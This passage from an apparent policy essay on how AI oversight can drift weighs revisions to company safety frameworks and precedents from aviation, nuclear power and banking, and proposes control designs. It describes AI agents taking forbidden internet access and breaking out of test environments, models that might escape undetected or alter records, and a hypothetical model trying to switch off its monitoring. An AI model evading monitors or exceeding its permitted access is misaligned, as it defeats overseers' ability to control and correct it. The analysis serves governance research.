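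AI developers will find it harder to build up evidence this way because they keep replacing their frontier models. K-12 was much the same organism in 1981 as in 1976, so each study added to what scientists knew about it. Fredrickson (1991) also warns against judging Asilomar by the fact that the feared harms never appeared. The initial caution and the later relaxation could both have been right, given what people knew at each point.

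### What the timing of a change can show

Barkett and colleagues propose judging policy changes by their timing. They treat changes that follow new safety information as a sign of learning, and changes that follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, as a sign of drift. They also expect drift to make a policy's language more permissive and its clauses about competitors more entrenched, whereas they expect learning to qualify or strengthen its capability thresholds.

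Testing whether revisions follow competitive events requires only public documents, not knowledge of executives' motives. But in a fast-moving industry, most revisions would follow such an event by chance. Suppose rivals release major models at random times, once a month on average. Even if a company ignored its rivals completely, the chance of at least one release in the month before a given revision would be 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. Researchers would have to show that revisions follow releases more often than that, and they have few revisions to work with. Anthropic's main changes between October 2024 and July 2026 fell in only seven different months.

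If a rival releases a powerful model and no serious harm follows, the release may be both commercial pressure and evidence about the danger. "Qualifying" a threshold can also mean loosening it. Anthropic's added conditions made its automated-research threshold clearer but mostly harder to reach. They could therefore count as learning under Barkett and colleagues' test, even though they were also a way to postpone stronger duties.

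### More questions to ask about a revision

A company has an obvious motive to loosen a limit it has just reached, so it matters whether the change came before or after that point. When the timing is ambiguous, other questions help. Approval means more if it comes from people who do not benefit from the change. A new check can make up for the loss of an old one only if it addresses the same danger. Outsiders have less reason to trust an explanation they cannot verify.

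The table applies these questions to the DNA guidelines and three revisions of AI companies' frameworks.

| Question | DNA guidelines eased, 1978–81 | OpenAI may adjust safeguards if a rival lacks them, April 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard, May 2025 | Anthropic drops its implied pause commitment, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did new safety evidence prompt it? | Largely | No, it anticipates rivals' behavior | Unclear: Anthropic cited a judgment about who might steal a model | Partly: tests had proved inconclusive |
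| Had the limit been reached? | Yes, it was holding up research | No, the clause is for future cases | Yes, the standard was taking effect | Unclear: one threshold was close, but nothing had forced a pause |
| Who approved it? | NIH, with public comment | OpenAI itself | Anthropic itself | Anthropic itself |
| Was there a substitute check? | Local committees and open meetings | Public notice of any adjustment | None cited | Risk Reports and a public roadmap |
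| Can outsiders verify the reason? | Mostly | Only if they can compare both companies' safeguards | Hardly | Partly: they can't know what rivals would have done |

The DNA guidelines show that a company or agency may have good reason to loosen a limit after reaching it, because people may not know which parts of a rule are unworkable until they try to follow it. This makes Anthropic's security change hard to classify. An outside reviewer with access to the company's security plans might be able to tell whether the company was learning from experience or avoiding an expensive duty, but Rost points out that no external body could demand a justification for the May 2025 revision.

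OpenAI's clause comes closest to drift as Barkett and colleagues define it, because a competitor's carelessness can trigger weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise, but it would make that judgment under the same pressure that triggered the clause.

Anthropic's pause decision remains the most disputed because the replacement checks serve a different purpose. A Risk Report can show that a danger is unacceptable but does not oblige the company to stop. How much that matters depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused.

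### Scoring oversight against a fixed standard

Judging revisions one at a time can miss a gradual decline, so a measure of the overall strength of oversight would help. Rost rates six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six dimensions from political theory. The table shows the questions in simplified form and the ratings for the US regulator of AI medical devices and for the voluntary commitments of frontier developers.

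| Dimension | What it asks | Medical device regulator | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Could the people affected reasonably accept the public reasons for decisions? | Adequate | Failing |
| Accountability | Can an independent body see conduct, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Strong | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or halt the AI? | Strong | Strained |
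| Non-domination | Can affected people effectively contest decisions? | Adequate | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Do decisions happen at the lowest level that can make them well? | Adequate | Strained |
| Institutional resilience | Would oversight survive the failure of one part? | Strained | Failing |

Of the other arrangements, the EU's AI Act and AI tools used in criminal sentencing each have three strained ratings. The UK's AI Security Institute has three strained and one failing. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Rost includes as a possible model for AI, has two strained.

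Oversight appears weaker where AI is more capable, but this may be because the most capable systems also have the youngest and least powerful overseers. Rost acknowledges that six cases are not enough to separate these explanations. The US Food and Drug Administration has regulated products since 1906, while voluntary AI commitments date from 2023, and ranking the cases by the age of their oversight would fit the ratings about as well as ranking them by capability.

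Rost made all 36 ratings himself, using his own framework. He marks three as borderline, and at least one other is debatable. He rates the British institute as failing on corrigibility but the companies' commitments as only strained, because companies can correct their own models. But the institute tests some of those same models, and its existence can't make them harder to correct. Adding up the strained and failing ratings also treats a small gap in local authority as equal to a complete lack of consequences for misconduct.

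Rost scored each arrangement only once, which is the biggest weakness for detecting drift. Several independent raters could repeat the scoring every year using the same criteria, and rate some old cases again to check that their own standards hadn't changed. Until then, the scores are more useful for finding weak points than for judging whether oversight has weakened.

### The case that institutions will catch up

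Oversight of a new technology has often started weak and grown after visible failures, so weak oversight is not necessarily a sign of decline. The United States passed steamboat safety laws in 1838, 1852 and 1871, as boiler explosions kept killing passengers. Frontier AI developers had no published safety frameworks before 2023. They have them now, and there are also state laws and outside evaluators. After the 2026 break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their testing. On this view, a few loosened promises matter less than the overall growth of oversight.

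Institutions may also have more time than forecasts of rapid AI progress imply. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and their adoption. Each takes time, so they expect the largest economic and social effects to unfold over decades. A hospital, for example, needs time to reorganize its work around a new model.

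In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect human and organizational change to set the pace. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and that society should put more effort into resilience, its ability to withstand harm and recover.

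Competition may also help. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that pressure to release new models has given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools, because a model that ignores instructions is a bad product. This argument is strongest for faults that customers notice and weaker for dangerous behavior that appears only inside the company or in rare circumstances.

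Slow adoption gives overseers less protection against dangers inside AI companies, because a company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or government departments to adopt it. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up the company's progress.

Oversight can also take decades to catch up. The three steamboat laws span 33 years, and *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article on lessons for AI regulation, lists all three among efforts that failed to prevent harm. Amodei wants AI regulation to begin with transparency, which would supply evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that this approach looks "dangerously naive" if powerful AI is one or two years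 away, as Amodei estimates.

### Failures that leave no second chance

Institutions can learn from a disaster only if enough of society survives it and investigators can work out what went wrong. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large AI failure might meet neither condition. After *Challenger*, engineers could examine the remains of the booster and trace the accident to its joint. An AI system that escaped human control might leave nobody able to correct it, or might alter the records investigators would need.

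Even if most failures are recoverable, learning from them can be risky. Suppose one serious AI failure in 100 is unrecoverable, and governments need to see 20 serious failures before they build adequate oversight. The chance that at least one of the 20 would be unrecoverable is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If five failures were enough, the chance would fall to about 5%.

The real figures are unknown, and someone who thinks unrecoverable failures are practically impossible can reasonably reject the example. Small failures may also come first and give a clear warning, as the break-in at Hugging Face did for uncontrolled agents. But a small failure helps only if it resembles the larger danger. A company could fix every escape it detects and learn little about a model that waits until it can escape undetected.

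Biologists in the 1970s restricted their work while the danger was still hypothetical, and NIH relaxed the rules as it learned more. The restrictions delayed useful research, and Fredrickson's history describes two and a half years in which the guidelines barely changed while the science advanced. Similar restrictions on AI could delay medical advances, and people could die as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But governments can end a pause that proves unnecessary, even if they can't recover the lost time, while after some AI failures they may have no chance to tighten the rules.

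## What keeps oversight strong

Aviation and nuclear power have kept some strong checks for decades, though most of them began after an accident. Some rely on investigators, witnesses and rival companies to find problems that the people in charge have missed or grown used to. Others are rules that set in advance what happens if the evidence is unclear or nobody acts.

### Independent accident investigation

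A regulator that investigates an accident may have to criticize its own rules. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) avoids this conflict because it doesn't regulate. It started in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it fully separate in 1974. Overseers can come to depend on the organizations they judge, and the NTSB's independence counters this. Its investigators can also trace a warning that got lost between several organizations.

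Congress funds the NTSB, whose five members come from both parties. The board can subpoena records and witnesses, and it publishes its findings, but it can't order anyone to change anything. It has investigated more than 153,000 aviation accidents, according to its *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. Of the more than 12,700 recommendations it had closed by 2024, recipients had carried out 82%. One set of recommendations followed a 2022 seaplane crash that killed ten people after a missing lock ring let part of the tail controls separate. The manufacturer then told mechanics never to reuse the ring and rewrote its assembly instructions, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

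The 82% figure doesn't measure how many accidents the board prevented. It excludes recommendations that are still open, and organizations probably accept cheap recommendations more readily than expensive ones. Some organizations might have made the changes anyway.

The board also depends on others to act before a crash. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the NTSB found 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial planes there from October 2021 to December 2024. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told FlightGlobal that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have looked at these data at any time. Controllers near the airport often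 relied on pilots to keep their own distance. Homendy (2026) explained in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that it was harder for a controller to notice when this practice was failing because it had repeatedly worked.

The NTSB's independence has become less secure. President Trump dismissed its vice chair in May 2025 and another member, Todd Inman, in March 2026. The White House accused Inman of drinking on the job and harassing staff, which he denied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct* (2026). In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. A federal court applied that ruling to the NTSB in October, according to Krumins, Price and Abufarha's *Brown v.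 Trump* (2026). If the decision stands, Congress may be unable to protect members of a similar AI board from dismissal.

Barkett and colleagues recommend an AI version of the US National Transportation Safety Board. After the break-in at Hugging Face, such a body could have set its own scope and asked what OpenAI's staff were thinking in May, which the outside review left out. A plane crash is public and usually leaves wreckage, but an AI company may be the only one that knows about an incident and may hold all the logs. So investigators would need laws requiring companies to report incidents and preserve the records.

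### Confidential incident reporting

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines.

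The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in April 1976, lets pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report such near misses. It counters structural secrecy by carrying warnings between companies, and it lets people speak up without confronting their managers. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognized that people would hesitate to trust a program run by the agency that punishes them.

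NASA's analysts read each report, remove identifying details and destroy the original. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA won't fine people or suspend their certificates for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually gets more than 10,000. *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (NASA, 2026) puts the total at over 2.3 million reports and 8,150 safety alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. The reports also contributed to a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation and activities in the cockpit at critical moments such as takeoff and landing.

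NASA acknowledges that no one can know how many accidents its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has prevented. It does not verify the reports, according to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, and it has no authority to fix the problems they describe. A rise in voluntary reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that more people trust the system.

A similar system for AI could have been useful in 2026. If OpenAI's staff had reported their agents' forbidden internet access in May, Anthropic could have checked its own test environments about two months earlier. But with so few frontier developers, removing names might not hide which company a report came from, and the details could help hackers. The FAA can also offer pilots leniency because it can suspend their certificates. AI researchers have no such certificate, so they would mainly need protection from their employers,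 and even with that protection they could report only what they noticed.

### Peer inspection in nuclear power

The nuclear industry also failed to pass on a warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and cooling water escaped, but the operators recovered in time. On March 28, 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The instruments misled the operators, who had not trained for that combination of faults, and part of the reactor core melted.

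Later that year the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund through dues. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants. INPO grades each plant privately, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's assessments when setting premiums. The companies accepted this scrutiny because another accident at one plant could have turned the public and the regulator against all of them. *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, takes its title from this shared risk.

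The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) mainly counters complacency, since visiting engineers may question a fault that the plant's own staff have learned to live with. Industry executives credit INPO's success to their own involvement and the candor of its private reviews. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), US reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the Three Mile Island accident and over 90% in the late 2000s.

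The rise in running time is weak evidence about safety, because running time measures output and a plant could raise it by postponing repairs. The starting figure was low partly because the accident had forced plants to close for changes. Government regulation also became stricter, and companies learned to refuel faster.

INPO has also relied on the regulator's powers. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO, which had criticized the plant for years, then told the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and top executives left. But neither INPO nor the regulator caught the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in time. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid down to a thin inner lining.

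The commission on the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster proposed a similar institute for oil companies, but as a supplement to government oversight. According to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*, the commission doubted that the industry's trade association could set reliable standards while also lobbying for the industry.

Like nuclear companies, AI developers have some shared interest in one another's safety, because one company's disaster could bring strict rules for all. But nuclear companies mostly sold power in separate regions, so they lost little by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and inspectors from a rival would see valuable secrets. The public would also learn nothing from grades that were kept private.

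### Safety cases

A safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, which counters the tendency to treat an uneventful past as proof of safety. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, following the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people. The operator must identify the main hazards and show a regulator how it controls them. In nuclear power the standard can be numerical. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites the US expectation that a reactor design will have a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

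Complacency can undermine even a safety case. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had widely assumed the plane was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years.

Safety cases are harder for frontier AI developers to write. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that nobody can yet write a complete one for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that took the requirement seriously would probably have to pause. A company working under its own framework would be tempted to accept a weaker argument. An outside reviewer with the authority to reject the safety case makes it harder for the company to do this, but the reviewer may not know what is missing from it.

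### Thresholds with automatic consequences

People who are free to decide whether to act often wait. In the 1980s US regulators let many failing savings banks stay open, and the eventual losses grew. In 1991 Congress required regulators to take specific steps when a bank's capital fell below set levels. If capital falls far enough, they generally have to take over the bank within 90 days.

The Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that these rules had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund during the financial crisis. Automatic rules depend on the measurement that triggers them. These rules are triggered by low capital, and one reason they fell short is that capital often falls only after a bank is already in trouble. Silicon Valley Bank's main capital ratio was still well above the minimum shortly before it failed.

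*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring whether oversight is keeping up with development. For every new model, the developer would publish how long it took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. If a company built a model every two months and one team needed three months to review each, after a year the company would have built six models and the team would have reviewed four.

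To counter lag directly, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a developer announce beforehand which tests and incident reviews it must complete before its next major step. An unfinished review would eventually mean a pause. They don't treat any particular gap between the two times as dangerous, and they admit that people would still use judgment in defining and measuring the trigger. They also expect developers to game it, so an outside supervisor should keep the records to prevent a company from reporting that it started building later than it did.

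### Updates that happen by default

Automatic updates can keep a rule from becoming outdated. Congress has to vote to raise the federal minimum wage, but since 1975 Social Security benefits have risen automatically with prices.

A similar default can work for controversial decisions. Members of Congress used to protect military bases in their own districts, even unneeded ones. Congress eventually let an independent commission draw up a list of closures. Once the president approved the list, it took effect unless Congress rejected it as a whole. Five rounds between 1988 and 2005 closed more than 350 installations.

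A regulator could lower the computing threshold in an AI law every year to match gains in training efficiency, unless it published a reason not to. A company that wanted to keep the old threshold would have to object openly. But the updated threshold would still not account for improvements made after training, and it could eventually cover small developers whose models are harmless. Legislators could also suspend the updates.

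A rule with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it. Expiry dates suit permissions but are a poor choice for safeguards, because opponents could end a safeguard by doing nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI agent to have a named owner, a stated purpose and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it.

### A second key

Under a two-key rule, a dangerous action needs approval from two people who do not answer to each other. This counters competitive pressure, because an executive who fears losing a race can't approve the action alone. Embedded evaluators can observe a company's work from the inside, but they can't veto such actions.

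Rosenbacke and colleagues would introduce an outside supervisor gradually. First, each developer would publish who can stop which actions. Next, developers would sign a contract that lets the supervisor stop them from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting agents work outside a sealed test environment. Laws would come last. Banking offers a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks let their shared clearing house examine its members and expel those that failed.

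The supervisor's team would work inside the company but draw its pay from a fund that all participating developers contribute to. The team would raise a concern with a named senior manager, then with the board, and then with an independent body, with a deadline at each stage. The company could not dismiss the person who holds the power to stop. An emergency stop would be short unless the independent body extended it, and the company could appeal quickly. Any override would go on record with the reason and the name of the person responsible. The restrictions on training and release would begin only once an agreed number of developers had signed, so the first to sign would not fall behind.

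Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. A developer that faces an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract, restructure, or move the work to another country. The supervisor would still need the company's cooperation and would often hire people who had worked in the industry. Supervisors may also fail to use their powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023. A person also can't stop a system that acts faster than people can respond. Three of the researchers disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way.

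Under the proposal, the independent body would decide what counts as a complete review and whether to extend a stop. But the detailed plan gives it five to seven members, perhaps only one of them an AI safety researcher, who would judge companies' public answers without examining models. The body would need far more technical staff to rule on a disputed stop within days.

### When strict rules backfire

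China introduced automatic halts to stock trading in January 2016. If prices fell 7%, trading ended for the day. This happened twice in the first week, apparently in part because investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, and the regulator suspended the rule. An AI developer might similarly rush to start a large training run before a limit took effect, or split it into smaller runs that each stay below the limit.

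Harsh consequences also discourage honesty. Anthropic's old policy, for example, made it harder to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people who fear personal blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They propose judging people by whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, not by whether the decision turned out well. The aviation reporting system likewise protects people who admit honest mistakes.

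Requiring more approvals also blocks more harmless work. If two reviewers must both approve a project, and each independently rejects 10% of safe projects by mistake, together they block 19% of safe projects. That may be acceptable for training a frontier model but not for every software update.

Oversight rules need some flexibility. It is safer to let experts revise the tests than to let managers change who must approve the result. A rule can also allow exceptions if each one has a stated reason, expires, and is reported to the people who need to know. Some of the officials who decided to launch *Challenger* were never told about NASA's waivers for the shuttle boosters.

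### One decision under two designs

Suppose a developer wants to use a new model for its own research. In 200 test runs, the model twice tried to switch off its monitoring. The safety team can't tell whether the model was pursuing its own goal or trying to fix an apparent fault. The table compares a typical voluntary framework with a design that combines the stronger rules.

| Question | Voluntary framework | Stronger design |
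|---|---|---|
| Who sees the evidence? | The safety team, executives, and any outside evaluators the company admits | The same people, plus a supervisor with a right to the full test records |
| Who has the burden of proof? | Often those who want to wait | Those who want to use the model |
| Who decides? | Executives | Executives and the supervisor, who must both agree |
| What happens if the evidence stays unclear? | Executives can let use begin | The model stays in a sealed test environment |
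| What if the two sides disagree? | The executives' decision stands | The stop stands until it expires, or until the independent body extends or lifts it |

Under the voluntary framework, the executives might sincerely decide that two attempts to switch off monitoring in 200 test runs are tolerable, especially if a rival is close behind. If the model then did 10,000 tasks a day and behaved as it had in testing, it would make about 100 such attempts a day, or about 3,000 by the time a public analysis came out 30 days later. California officials would eventually receive a summary but could not stop the model's use.

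In the stronger design, the developer would have to explain the two attempts or show that its safeguards would contain such behavior. In the meantime, the supervisor could approve limited use, such as research without internet access or the ability to change the monitoring software. That permission might expire after 30 days unless both sides renewed it.

If the model was harmless, the company would lose several weeks of faster research. The supervisor might also be too cautious, since people would blame it more for a disaster than for a delay. And the design would fail if the company hid the two test runs or described ordinary use as further testing. The supervisor therefore needs direct access to the logs and a definition of "use" that the company can't change.

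### Checks on a government-run project

A government that built advanced AI would have the conflicting jobs of promoting it and policing it, as the Minerals Management Service did with drilling. Hastings-Woodhouse examines a project in which the US government takes over the development of AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. A single project would not have to race American companies, but it could still race China.

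Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority. The project's staff would have to present a safety case before training a model, after its initial training, before using it internally, and before giving it more access. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. Any technical employee could trigger a short pause, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. One team would audit the project's precautions and another would estimate the risk. A separate group would track China's progress, so that the people building the AI could not exaggerate it to justify moving faster.

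The board would resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Trump has since dismissed a member of that commission, and the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling may make it easier for a president to remove experts who vote for a pause. Congress could reduce this weakness by requiring the board to report to it directly and by funding each stage only after the board approves it.
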